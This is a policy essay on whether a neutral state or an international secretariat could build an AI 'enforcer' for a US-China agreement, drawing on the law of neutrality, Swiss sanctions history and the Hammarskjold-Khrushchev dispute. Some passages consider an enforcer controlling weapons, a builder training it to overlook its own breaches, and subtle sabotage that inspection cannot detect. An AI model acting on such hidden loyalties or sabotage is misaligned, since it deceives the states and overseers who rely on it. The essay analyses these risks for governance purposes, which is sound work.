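# Could neutral states or international civil servants build a frontier AI system?

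## The question and what a reader needs to know first

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and researchers and advocacy groups have drafted agreements that might keep the competition from ending in war or catastrophe. Such an agreement could cap the size of AI systems, forbid some lines of research or limit certain weapons. It would also need a way to find out who breaks it. One suggestion is an enforcer, an AI system that would detect breaches of a global security agreement and, in stronger versions, act to stop them.

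The United States and China would each have reason to distrust an enforcer that the other had built, so a third party might build it instead. One candidate is a neutral state such as Switzerland, which stays out of other states' wars and military alliances by law or declared policy. Another is an international secretariat, the permanent staff of an international organisation, who may not take instructions from any government. But Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, points out that most leading AI laboratories are in those two countries, the United States and China. A neutral builder would therefore start well behind, and might have to get its chips, engineers and protection from the powers the enforcer would police.

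### What an enforcer would do

*Freeing Thucydides*, a short and openly speculative essay that credits its central idea to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, explains why anyone would want such a system. War is costly, so there is almost always a settlement both sides would prefer to fighting, even when one of them is nearly certain to win. The essay follows the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell in giving two reasons why states fight anyway. States hide facts about themselves that the other side would need to find the settlement, and they cannot bind themselves to keep it. A country that disarms first has only its neighbour's promise, which the neighbour can break at will. Within a country, the state solves this problem by punishing people who break contracts, but rival powers have never trusted a global institution with enough force to punish them. The essay suggests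 that an AI system might fill this gap if it came with strong guarantees that it would follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely.

According to the essay, an enforcer must "detect and punish defection". These are separate jobs, and whoever builds the system must meet very different demands for each.

Detection means gathering evidence, comparing it with what the agreement allows and reporting the result. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that Washington and Beijing lead an agreement to limit how large training runs can be and to restrict research that could make AI more dangerous. Verification is a key part of their proposal because the parties do not trust each other. A detector would presumably look for undeclared data centres, chips missing from the count and training runs above the limit. Some of this work needs little or no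 AI. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a data centre behind a "Glass Perimeter", in which an adversarial counterparty, the Verifier, confirms that the machines are doing what their owner claims. A splitter on the outgoing line lets both parties see all the data that leaves the building. The design is at an early stage, and it gives the Verifier only evidence, so somebody outside has to decide what to do if the owner cheats.

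Governments can remain responsible for acting on what an international monitor finds. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes an international agency that would monitor and verify, with restrictions on chip imports as its sanction. Only countries that signed a verifiable commitment to safe practices could accumulate large amounts of computing power. *Freeing Thucydides* goes much further and imagines an AI system in control of weapons. If a detector raises a false alarm, governments can argue over the evidence before anyone is hurt, but a system that acts on its own findings leaves no time for that, so its builder has to earn more trust.

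Neither power would accept the other's enforcer. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race between them will intensify as the technology advances. A system for detecting breaches needs access to data centres and laboratories, and perhaps to military networks, so the country that controlled it could use access granted by treaty to spy on the other. If the system could also act, its builder might have trained it to overlook the builder's own breaches or to turn on the rival in a crisis. Inspecting the system would not remove the suspicion. *Freeing Thucydides* concedes that looking inside a model does not by itself show how it will behave, that a jointly trained system could contain subtle sabotage, and that every method of verification needs to be verified too.

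The essay replies that verification needs only to be good enough for the parties to prefer an agreement to war or to being outgunned within months. It suggests that the rivals' own AI systems could inspect one another, train a successor together or hold it in joint custody. None of these options involves a neutral builder, which makes a neutral builder one of several ways to get an enforcer. That route appeals mainly to people who doubt that the rivals could build an enforcer together.

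### Training, weights and compute

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, computers run examples through the function, measure how far each output falls from the desired one, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, calls the resulting weights "just a list of numbers", and anyone who copies the list has the model. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can then download and run these open-weight models. A thief who copies secret weights can also run the model, but does not get the staff and machines needed to produce the next version.

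Compute is the computing power that training and running a model consume. Its basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and the size of a training run is the total number of such operations:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of training

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 such operations a second at the precision common in training. Ten thousand of them, running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 percent of full speed, would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Since chip stocks mix several kinds of chip, analysts often measure them in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. After training, an enforcer that watched the world around the clock would still need a stock of chips for as long as the agreement lasted.

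A frontier AI system is a general-purpose system at or near the best capability that exists at the time, so the standard rises as AI improves. In early 2023 Swissinfo's *A ‘neutral’ hub for artificial intelligence in the Swiss Alps* reported that the most sophisticated AI tools had solved only 20 percent of ARC, a collection of abstract puzzles that the engineer François Chollet created in 2019 as an intelligence test for machines. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 percent on the first version of the test, and 87.5 percent with much more computing power. A developer that set out in early 2023 to match the best system at that time, and took two years to do it, would have built an outdated system. Staying at the frontier means training new systems repeatedly, on more chips each time. A developer that stays a fairly steady number of months behind is a fast-follower.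 Whether an enforcer could do its work from that position is a separate question from whether a neutral developer could reach the frontier.

### Who has proposed a neutral or international builder

In the best-known Swiss proposal, Fischer and Wenger (2019), of the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, called for a politically neutral, international hub for basic AI research. The hub would do fundamental research at a globally competitive level, study the technical and social risks, help develop norms and best practices, and train researchers. Membership would in principle be open to all states, though a "coalition of the willing" would probably have to start it. States would contribute according to their means, in money or in kind. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the hub could be autonomous but report to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. Switzerland would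 host it because of its neutrality, its UN offices, its universities and its position outside the European Union.

None of this amounts to a frontier system. The hub would also share its results with all its members as a collective good, whereas an enforcer's builder could hardly share the weights, because a state that held a copy could practise evading the enforcer. Fischer and Wenger also recognised the competition from companies, which they wrote attracted the leading researchers with computing power, vast datasets and high salaries.

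Switzerland's efforts since then have been smaller. Lab42, which opened in Davos in July 2022 and presents itself as a home for politically neutral AI, had a dozen researchers and relied on donations when Swissinfo visited. Fischer told Swissinfo that she still thought Switzerland was a credible host, but that cooperation on AI had become increasingly difficult. The article pointed to the new American export controls on chips for China. (An export control is a state's legal power to forbid or license the transfer of goods, software or access to foreigners.) ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) places the country's advantage in trusted convening and practical governance "rather than scale", but building a frontier AI system requires scale.

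A larger group of proposals is called "CERN for AI", after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states jointly fund and govern. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the call to the American scientist Gary Marcus, who wanted a collaboration on CERN's scale that would share its results globally. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) counts five distinct concepts that the phrase now covers and finds no consistent opinion on the form, function or purpose of such a body.

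Many of the proposals do not involve building a frontier system. Science|Business reported on a proposed institute, EDIRAS, that would spread AI tools for scientists across Europe. Another proposal is a centre for safety research and testing. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" with its own compute and engineers, which would study advanced models through access agreements with the companies that make them. Chatham House examines much the same idea and doubts that the institute would control the most capable systems itself. The institute would depend on companies for information they prefer to keep private, its staff might leave for better-equipped employers, and big technology firms might capture it. An institution that built a frontier system for an enforcer would face all of these problems, with higher stakes.

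European politicians mostly use "CERN for AI" to mean something different. When Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, used the phrase in February 2025, she was announcing very large data centres called "gigafactories". A Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the initiative was normally for EU countries and that the reference to CERN was symbolic (*Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*). Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens objected in *The European Commission is playing with words* that the real CERN rests on a treaty, public money and independence from industry and any single government, and that the Commission's plans have none of these. They proposed a public research centre to restore Europe's technological sovereignty. The Italian Democratic Party backs a similar centre, and its innovation spokeswoman cited estimates that it would initially cost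 €700 million to €1 billion a year (*CERN per l'IA, Bonaldi*, Il Riformista).

Other proposals do call for a frontier laboratory. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists a "CERN for Frontier AI" as one possible form, and suggests that states might share the cost of a computing cluster too expensive for most of them alone. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, proposes merging the efforts of many companies and countries into one civilian project that would eventually become the leading developer. He puts security first, then safety, then capability, because thieves would otherwise steal whatever the project invented. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint by the Brussels think tank CFG, calls for €30–35 billion over three years and an institution able "one day" to advance the most capable systems. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*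 (2025) makes a comparable case to middle powers, countries with real AI capacity but too little to sustain frontier development alone. The most drastic proposal, in TIME's *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, is the Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a single international facility for advanced AI, with independent development anywhere else made illegal.

An international institution is not necessarily neutral, however. CFG's institution would at first belong to EU and associated European states and to trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, so Beijing would have little reason to regard it as impartial. As far as their designs show, these proposals were not meant to create an enforcer either. Their aims are safer AI, shared benefits or European independence. The Future of Life Institute's proposal comes closest, because it pairs a monitoring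 agency with a central facility for all frontier training, but the agency would supervise the release of models rather than use a model to supervise states. The newest appeal, from around 400 scientists in October 2026, asks for an international body to set containment standards and register security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). That body would oversee AI development without building any systems itself.

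### The argument for a neutral builder

The case for a neutral enforcer therefore has to be put together from parts. It needs three premises:

1. Rival powers would trust a builder that is not itself a rival.
2. Such a builder can obtain the compute, the people and the security that the work requires.
3. Obtaining them does not put the builder under its suppliers' control.

The first premise is appealing because a builder with no stake in the contest has less motive to rig the system. But a model's behaviour is just as hard to read from its weights when the builder is neutral, and a suspicious government would also have to ask whether the other side had bribed or infiltrated the neutral staff. If the premise fails, the builder's competence doesn't matter, because the powers will not submit to the system it builds. Their remaining options would be to build an enforcer jointly or to use arrangements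 like the Glass Perimeter, in which each side checks the other directly.

The second premise could fail totally or partially. Without enough chips or engineers, there would be no enforcer, or one so far behind the frontier that a cheating state's own systems could outwit it. Having both without adequate security may be worse than having neither, because the project would then be training a frontier system that others could steal. If the premise failed only partially, a neutral state or secretariat could still host negotiations, run inspections or operate a narrow detector, which would be useful but would achieve much less than the original idea was meant to.

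The third premise is the least discussed of the three and probably the most fragile. Brundage runs into it when he suggests that the US National Security Agency might regularly test his project's defences. He sees no better way to secure the project than close government involvement, but he admits that this can become, or look like, capture by the national security state. Suppliers can also cut off access. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading frontier model. According to *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), the motive was domestic cybersecurity, and Washington had not seriously considered the effect on allies, who also lost access. The US could deliberately cut off a neutral builder in the same way.

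If the third premise fails, a supplier can steer the enforcer or switch it off, so the enforcer is neutral only in name. The other power would notice and stop trusting it, so the first premise would fail too. The second and third premises are also in tension, because the builder must buy whatever it cannot make, and each purchase gives the seller some hold over it. A builder that used American chips, for instance, would have to convince Beijing that Washington could not do to the enforcer what it had done to Fable 5.

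## What makes a state neutral, and whether a builder can be

The case for a neutral builder starts from the premise that rival powers would trust a builder that is not itself a rival. But a state can stay out of a rivalry in one respect and not in another, and the word "neutral" covers at least four things:

1. Legal neutrality is the status of a state that takes no part in a war between other states and accepts the duties that international law attaches to that position.
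2. Non-alignment means belonging to no military alliance.
3. Impartial judgement means applying the same rules to both sides, whichever of them the result hurts.
4. Acceptability means that both rivals will let the state do a particular job.

Anyone can check whether a state is legally neutral or non-aligned. Impartial judgement is harder to observe, because it shows only in a state's decisions over time. The two rivals decide whether a state is acceptable to them, and they can change their minds at any time. The builder of an enforcer would need both rivals to accept it before it could get the job, and would need impartial judgement to do the job properly.

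### What the law asks of a neutral

The written law of neutrality comes from two Hague Conventions of 1907, one on land war and one on naval war. They make a neutral state's territory inviolable. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Neutrality* (2026), the state must in return stay out of the war, give neither side military supplies from its own stocks, keep both sides off its territory, and treat them equally in private exports of military equipment. An older list from the department adds a duty to ensure its own defence.

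These rules apply only to wars between states. They are also vague, as the Swiss Federal Council admits in *Clarity and guidance on neutrality policy* (2022). "Militarily relevant goods" can mean different things in different wars, and nobody has settled what a neutral's duties over its territory imply for cyber operations. An enforcer would raise similar questions. A neutral state could probably run one that only detected breaches, much as Switzerland joined a commission in 1953 to monitor the armistice in Korea. But if the enforcer disabled one side's weapons during a war, its owner would be taking part in that war, which a neutral may not do.

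A neutral's duty of equal treatment also conflicts with enforcing an agreement. Under the law, a neutral must treat the belligerents alike, whichever of them started the war, while an enforcer has to treat the state that broke the agreement differently from the one that kept it. The law makes an exception for measures that the UN Security Council orders, but the United States and China each hold a veto there, and either could block a finding against itself, as Russia did in February 2022.

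An agreement could try to settle this in advance, and Switzerland once accepted such an arrangement. When it joined the League of Nations in 1920, the terms excused it from the League's military measures but not from economic sanctions. In 1935 it adopted some of the League's sanctions against Italy for attacking Abyssinia (now Ethiopia). In 1938, as tensions in Europe rose, it stopped taking part in sanctions altogether, with the consent of the League's council. The arrangement had therefore ended by the time the Second World War began a year later, when collective enforcement would have mattered most.

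### One kind of neutrality without the others

According to the Swiss Federal Council, any state may declare itself neutral in a war unless an alliance obliges it to fight. The United States did so in the war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s, while it was a leading member of NATO. India belongs to no alliance and has taken a neutral position on the war in Ukraine, but this is a political choice unrelated to the law of neutrality. Only Switzerland and Austria have a permanent neutrality that international law recognises.

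Legal neutrality and non-alignment together do not guarantee impartial judgement. Switzerland was in no alliance and at war with nobody in 1951, but under pressure mainly from Washington it secretly agreed to take part in the Western embargo against the Communist bloc. American and German intelligence also controlled Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. *Operation RUBICON* (2023) concludes that Swiss complicity in this arrangement probably did not violate the law of neutrality, but that it fits the country's image as a "Western neutral".

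A state can be neutral in name while another state decides what its neutrality involves. After French troops invaded Switzerland in 1798, France formally recognised Swiss neutrality and decided how it would work in practice. A builder whose supplier could dictate terms would be in much the same position. Swiss policy is to avoid peacetime dependencies that would make a neutral's duties hard to keep in a war, and a builder that relied on one of the powers for its chips would have such a dependency.

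Acceptability does not require neutrality. Powerful states and international organisations also mediate between enemies, and the Federal Council concedes that neutrality is no longer an absolute requirement for mediators, though being neutral adds to their credibility.

### Switzerland's sanctions against Russia

Four days after Russia attacked Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Switzerland decided to adopt the European Union's first packages of sanctions in full. Its government argued that this was compatible with neutrality, since the law of neutrality neither requires nor forbids economic sanctions. Swiss policy as a whole favoured Ukraine, but the government kept to the letter of the law where it required equal treatment. It extended its restrictions on exports of certain military goods to Russia to cover Ukraine too. It also refused to send helmets and bulletproof vests to the Ukrainian army,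 turned down German and Danish requests to pass on Swiss-made arms to Ukraine, and closed its airspace to military flights by either side. But Swiss companies could still sell components to European arms makers whose finished weapons might go to Ukraine, provided the Swiss share did not exceed half the value.

It is harder to say whether the policy was impartial. A state that punished every violator of the UN Charter's ban on the use of force alike would be impartial, even though only violators would suffer. Switzerland condemned Russia for violating that ban, but its own record on sanctions is less uniform. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Switzerland adopted only the EU sanctions tied directly to the annexation, and otherwise just tried to stop people from using Swiss territory to evade the EU's measures. It was chairing the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe that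 year and wanted both sides to see it as a credible mediator. In 2011 it declined to join the EU's oil embargo on Iran, largely because it was acting as go-between for Washington and Tehran.

The Federal Council defends its change of course in 2022 by pointing to the scale of the invasion and to Russia's willingness to negotiate in 2014. Both decisions may well have been sensible, but the government based them on what Switzerland could achieve by staying on good terms with the offender as well as on the offence itself. If an enforcer worked like that, the powers could not predict what penalty a breach would bring.

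A power can evidently accept a neutral state for one job and reject it for another. In August 2022, Russia refused a Swiss offer to represent Ukraine's interests in Russia and Russia's in Ukraine. A Russian foreign ministry spokesman said that Switzerland had "lost its status of a neutral state", according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia says Swiss no longer neutral, can't act as go-between with Ukraine* (2022). At the time, Switzerland was still representing Russia in Georgia, as it had since the war of 2008, and the United States in Iran, as it had since 1980, according to DW's *Moscow*.

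This is a bigger problem for an enforcer than for a mediator, who can often avoid blaming anyone. An effective enforcer will eventually accuse one of the powers, which will then have good reason to say that the builder is no longer neutral, as Russia said of Switzerland. Both powers would therefore have to commit in advance to accepting findings they dislike, but the enforcer was supposed to solve the problem that they can't make binding commitments.

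Switzerland's past also gives Washington more reason to trust it than it gives Beijing. The Federal Council says the country was firmly aligned with the West, ideologically and economically, during the Cold War and shares the values of its European neighbours today. China did not join the sanctions against Russia. If a breach of an AI agreement divided China from the West, Beijing would have to expect Switzerland to lean towards the West. India has a border dispute with China, though it might otherwise look like a better choice because it balances its relations with the United States, Russia and China.

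### The vote of September 2026

The sanctions also started an argument inside Switzerland. An association close to the right-wing Swiss People's Party launched a popular initiative to write a stricter neutrality into the constitution. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative*, it would have made neutrality "perpetual and armed" and barred cooperation with military alliances unless Switzerland was under attack or an attack was imminent. It would also have forbidden sanctions against belligerent states, except UN sanctions and measures to stop others from evading sanctions.

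On 27 September 2026, 70.15 percent of Swiss voters and every canton rejected the tighter neutrality rules. Foreign minister Ignazio Cassis said Switzerland could go on deciding about sanctions case by case, according to The Korea Times' *Swiss voters reject tighter neutrality rules that would have curbed NATO cooperation* (2026). The People's Party accepted the defeat and has no plans for another attempt, though one of its lawmakers said it might have to act again if the government adopted tougher sanctions. Hardly anyone had campaigned against neutrality itself. Helen Keller, a professor of international law in Zurich, said everyone in the country favours neutrality but each person understands something different by it, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Schweizer lehnen Abschottung durch strikte Neutralität ab*.

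The vote did not fully settle whether Swiss neutrality would suit a prospective builder, because both versions have drawbacks. The strict version would have made Switzerland more predictable and apparently more acceptable to Moscow, which urged the Swiss to vote for it, according to Business Standard's *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality in constitution*. But without UN approval, the government could not have punished a power at war, so a Swiss enforcer could have done little beyond reporting. The flexible version that voters kept leaves room to act, but it requires both powers to trust the discretion of whoever governs in Bern. Moscow's appeal also suggests that great powers will take an interest in the elections of a state whose neutrality matters to them.

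### Neutrals that stopped being neutral

Switzerland may give up its neutrality at any time, as Sweden and Finland did. Sweden adopted a policy of neutrality in the nineteenth century and Finland at the start of the Cold War. Both loosened it after joining the European Union, and Switzerland's Federal Council dates the final break to 2009, when they entered a Nordic defence arrangement. From then on they were non-aligned rather than neutral, which chiefly meant that they were not in NATO. The alliance began the process of admitting them in June 2022, four months after Russia's attack on Ukraine, and both are now members.

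Suppose Sweden had built an enforcer in 2015 and both powers had accepted the country as a non-aligned builder. Less than ten years later, the system would have belonged to a member of an American-led alliance, although nobody had stolen it or tampered with it. Sweden would have had good reasons to join, because a threatened country looks for allies. It also feels threatened in the same crises in which the enforcer is most needed. An agreement would therefore have to settle in advance who takes over the system if its builder joins a side.

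Neutrality is harder to abandon once it is in a state's constitution, but the state can still weaken it. Austria declared itself neutral in 1955, during the negotiations over the withdrawal of Allied troops, and then wrote neutrality into its constitution. It later agreed to take full part in the EU's common foreign and security policy, and in practice it no longer applies the law of neutrality to decisions made under that policy. It can still abstain, as it did when the EU decided to supply arms to Ukraine.

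### A host for summits and an outsider in Europe

Switzerland is well established as a meeting place. Geneva will host the next world summit on AI on 21–22 June 2027, and the Swiss minister Albert Rösti called the city "the natural home for this work" (quoted in NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026)). Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of CERN, will run the summit with nearly 6 million francs of federal money, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

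But hosting a summit is weak evidence of the trust that an enforcer needs. Britain, South Korea, France and India hosted the earlier summits, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). Britain and France belong to NATO, and South Korea is an American ally. Governments will attend a conference in almost any capital because they can keep their secrets and leave when they like. They might lose both protections if they let the host's machines into their data centres.

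Staying outside the European Union also limits Switzerland's access to European projects. In early 2025 Swissinfo reported that the country might be left out of the EU's planned AI projects. Andrea Rizzoli, who directs an AI institute in Lugano, pointed out that the EU already excludes non-members from work it considers strategic, such as cyber security. But Max Reddel of CFG, the think tank behind one of the "CERN for AI" blueprints, said Switzerland still had a chance of taking part, and Swiss universities had just been readmitted to European research programmes.

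Joining would give Switzerland access to semiconductors and European computing centres, according to Ricardo Chavarriaga, who heads the Swiss office of a network for European AI research. Diplo's *AI Summit in Geneva* acknowledges that Switzerland's own open model, Apertus, does not compete with the leading American and Chinese systems, so this access would help. But Fischer and Wenger, in Diplomatic Courier, argued that Switzerland was qualified to be a host partly because it was self-reliant as well as politically neutral. If it got its computing power by moving closer to the EU, it would lose some of that self-reliance and might look less neutral to China.

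### If the neutral state succeeded

Suppose a small neutral state overcomes all this and builds a system stronger than any army. Until then, other states had little reason to fear the country, because it could not threaten them, depended on foreign trade, needed them to respect its neutrality, and had citizens who wanted to stay out of trouble.

Once the system works, the state can threaten anyone. It still depends on trade for food and spare parts, but if it can disable its suppliers' weapons, it can also press them to keep supplying. It also needs other states' respect less. The Swiss Federal Council writes that neutrality "has never been an end in itself" and calls it an instrument for the country's security, independence and prosperity. On that reasoning, a state that acquired a better instrument would have no reason to remain neutral. The Hague rules would not hold it back much either,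 because they restrict what a neutral may do in other states' wars but do not limit how strong it may become.

Switzerland has not tried to expand since the middle of the sixteenth century and never took colonies, but this restraint may have come from weakness. doc.surf's *Swiss neutrality*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, describes the old Confederacy as expansionist until its defeat at Marignano in 1515. Schindler (1998) instead attributes the restraint to early Switzerland being a loose collection of small communities, which had allied to protect their self-government and preferred it to a larger and more powerful state. If that is right, the restraint might last even if the country became stronger. We can't tell from history which explanation is correct, because Switzerland has not been strong enough since then to be tempted to expand.

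A neutral state's voters are perhaps the best remaining safeguard. Even after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 89 percent of the Swiss wanted to keep neutrality, down from 97 percent at the beginning of 2022. But an enforcer would have to keep its methods largely secret, or the powers would learn how to evade it. Voters cannot easily restrain a use of the system that they never hear about.

The state that builds the system might honour the agreement in every large matter but favour itself in small ones, which is a likelier abuse than open conquest. Its interests could influence how much evidence it requires to establish a breach, whom it investigates first and how severe a penalty it imposes. For example, if the enforcer found that someone had paid for undeclared chips through the builder's own banks, the builder could spare those banks a scandal by setting a slightly higher standard of proof,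 without falsifying anything.

Neutral states have weighed such interests before. During the Second World War, Switzerland supplied Nazi Germany with arms and electricity, and gave it foreign currency in exchange for gold, some of which was looted. The Federal Council openly describes a tension between the short-term interest in trading with everyone, including belligerents, and the long-term interest in a rules-based international order. Switzerland adopted EU sanctions against Yugoslavia during the Kosovo conflict of 1998–99 partly because it had a large Kosovan community and might receive many refugees. A government is entitled to consider such interests in its own foreign policy, but an enforcer that did so would no longer be judging impartially, even if it favoured neither Washington nor Beijing.

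### Would fear of retaliation be enough?

One reply is that a small state has less to gain from domination than a great power and more to lose. It lacks the people to occupy and govern other countries, and a few nuclear weapons could destroy it. The argument can be put as a comparison. A state that cares only about its own advantage will abuse the system if

G > p × L

where G is what it would gain, p is the probability that others would successfully retaliate, and L is what it would then lose. Suppose that L is a hundred times G for the small state. It will behave as long as it puts the chance of successful retaliation above 1 percent. For a large power that could absorb a blow, L might be only five times G, and it would need to expect a chance above 20 percent. The figures are invented, but they show why a small state might stay restrained in circumstances where a great power would not.

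A decisive advantage undermines this, because it means p is close to zero. The size of the loss then hardly matters, and even a modest gain is enough. In practice the builder could never be sure it had reached that point, because its system would be untested and its opponents would have hidden submarines. With a threshold of 1 percent, even a little doubt matters a great deal. So the reply holds for a system that is very powerful but fallible.

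Small states have gained little from domination because they lacked the soldiers and officials to control others, but a sufficiently capable AI system could do much of that work. Any gains would also be shared among a few million people instead of hundreds of millions, so each could receive more. The threat of attack would do even less to deter petty favouritism, because nobody would bomb a country for investigating one side's data centres slightly less thoroughly.

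If the builder stays honest because it fears retaliation, the powers must remain able to retaliate, so the enforcer could never be strong enough to disarm them both. A small neutral state might be trusted with a detector, or with a system that imposes limited penalties, but hardly with one that nobody could resist.

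## What makes an international secretariat independent, and what such bodies have built

An international secretariat has no army, population or territory of its own, so it lacks some of the motives a neutral state might have to abuse an enforcer. But governments pay its budget, choose its head and supply its staff, all of whom are citizens of some country. In 1960 and 1961, the Soviet government and the UN Secretary-General argued publicly over whether such people can be impartial between rival powers, and creating an enforcer would reopen that argument.

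### The rule in Article 100

Article 100 of the United Nations Charter bars the Secretary-General and the staff from seeking or accepting instructions from any government or other outside authority. It also commits every member state to respect the "exclusively international character" of these officials' responsibilities and not to try to influence how they carry them out. The states' commitment matters as much as the officials', because an official can refuse an instruction but cannot stop a government from withholding money.

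Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN's second Secretary-General, traced the history of the rule in *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, a lecture he gave at Oxford on 30 May 1961. According to Hammarskjöld, the earliest plan for the League of Nations provided for nine national secretaries, each with a staff from his own country. Eric Drummond, the League's first Secretary-General, instead built a single staff that answered only to the League. His officials kept out of politics. They collected documents, did the preparatory work for decisions and carried the decisions out, but did not suggest what to decide. Drummond took this model from the British civil service, which can stay out of politics because a government above it makes the political choices.

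The UN Charter repeated the League's rule almost word for word, as China, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had jointly proposed. The founders also rejected a proposal that governments should approve the appointment of their own nationals, and another that states should elect the Secretary-General's deputies. But they gave the Secretary-General a much larger job than Drummond's. Under Article 98 the General Assembly and the Security Council can give him political tasks, and under Article 99 he can bring threats to peace before the Council himself. These powers gave him far more chances to favour one side than an official who only files documents would have.

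### Khrushchev's objection

In July 1960 the Security Council authorised Hammarskjöld to give military help to the government of the newly independent Congo. The province of Katanga had seceded, and the central government soon split into rival camps with different foreign backers. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, concluded that Hammarskjöld was helping the colonial powers. He took his complaint to the General Assembly on 23 September, in a speech recorded in the United Nations' *869th meeting* (1960).

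Khrushchev argued that one man, the UN Secretary-General, directed the staff and alone interpreted and carried out the decisions of the Security Council and the General Assembly. He said that the Western allies put forward a candidate acceptable to them for the post and that the staff was also one-sided, so the UN's daily work tended to favour the West. He proposed replacing the Secretary-General with three people representing the Western military alliances, the socialist states and the neutralist countries, so that no group would have to fear that the secretariat was working against it.

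The speech also linked the secretariat to disarmament. Under both the Soviet and the NATO proposals, the UN would have an international armed force to use once countries had disarmed. Khrushchev said that after the Congo it would be difficult to agree on such a force, because nobody could guarantee how it would be used. He was therefore objecting to something quite close to an enforcer, a neutral staff with the means to act against disarmed states.

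He told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". Lippmann inferred that the Soviet government no longer believed civil servants could be impartial. Hammarskjöld, who quoted Lippmann's article at Oxford, did not vouch for that inference, but he remarked that many non-communists did not believe in impartial civil servants either.

Khrushchev's reasoning may have been that everyone has convictions about a conflict as deep as the Cold War, and that officials with room for judgement will act on them, perhaps without noticing. Tighter instructions would not help, because a divided Security Council could agree only on vague ones. A power that wanted protection would therefore need its own representative in the office, with the right to block the others. The contrast with countries also makes sense, since a country's alliances are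 easier to check than an official's impartiality. In the same speech, Khrushchev suggested moving the UN's headquarters to Switzerland or Austria.

One part of Khrushchev's case was weak, because Moscow could have vetoed Hammarskjöld's appointment. The Charter requires the permanent members of the Security Council to agree on a Secretary-General. But that veto ends once the Secretary-General takes office, and Khrushchev wanted one that continued. Time pointed out that the three heads he proposed would have to agree unanimously, which would give Moscow a veto at every step. When President Kennedy looked for flexibility at their meeting in Vienna in 1961, Khrushchev told him that the demand was not negotiable.

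### Hammarskjöld's reply

Hammarskjöld distinguished between neutrality as taking no stand on political questions and neutrality as keeping national interests, group interests and ideologies from influencing an official's actions. He argued that the Charter rules out the first kind, since it allows the Council and the Assembly to give the Secretary-General political tasks, but that the Secretary-General still had a duty to be neutral in the second sense.

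He then rejected the idea that an official can stay neutral by doing nothing. The Council's original mandate for the Congo was a single paragraph telling him to help the central government in consultation with it. When that government broke apart, each faction claimed to be the lawful government, and UN members disagreed about which to support. Hammarskjöld repeatedly asked the Council to interpret the mandate, but often no interpretation could win a majority. Had he stopped work until the members agreed, states that had failed to block a decision could have blocked it afterwards by objecting to every step in carrying it out.

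If he had to act, he could at least reduce the influence of his own opinions. He listed the Charter's principles, international law and earlier resolutions as guides. He consulted the members' permanent missions in private and set up advisory committees of governments with opposing positions on the Congo and on the UN force in Egypt. He admitted that this still left enough discretion to expose the secretariat to charges of bias.

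Hammarskjöld relied on integrity for what remained. He said that an international civil servant may have sympathies and ideals and need not be "a neuter", but must know what his sympathies are and keep checking that they do not influence his actions, as every judge must. At a press conference two weeks later he accepted Khrushchev's premise but rejected his conclusion: "there is no neutral man, but there is, if you have integrity, neutral action".

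Hammarskjöld had the stronger argument. An official can hold political convictions and still act impartially, just as a referee can award a penalty against the team he grew up supporting. Khrushchev's argument depended on the further claim that convictions always determine what an official decides. His main evidence was the Congo, where governments did not even agree on what an impartial official should have done.

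But the reply shows only that officials can act neutrally. Rival powers also need to know whether they are doing so, and Hammarskjöld's last safeguard was an official's conscience, which no government can inspect. Even conscientious officials can correct only for the biases they notice in themselves. The comparison with judges also has limits. A judge publishes reasons, the parties can ask her to step aside, and a higher court can reverse her, but no court could overrule the Secretary-General on the Congo.

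Khrushchev's remedy would have been worse than the problem, because three heads who each spoke for a bloc would not even have tried to be impartial. An enforcer under them could never have accused a power whose representative objected. The UN did not adopt the plan. After Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash on a mission to the Congo in September 1961, its members chose another single Secretary-General.

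Khrushchev's worry about discretion is harder to dismiss, especially for a secretariat that builds an AI system. Its engineers would choose what to train the system on, how to weigh a missed breach against a false alarm, and when the system was ready. A treaty could not settle most of these choices in advance, and an advisory committee of diplomats could hardly review them all. The engineers would therefore have far more opportunities to favour one side than someone who runs a network of instruments under agreed rules.

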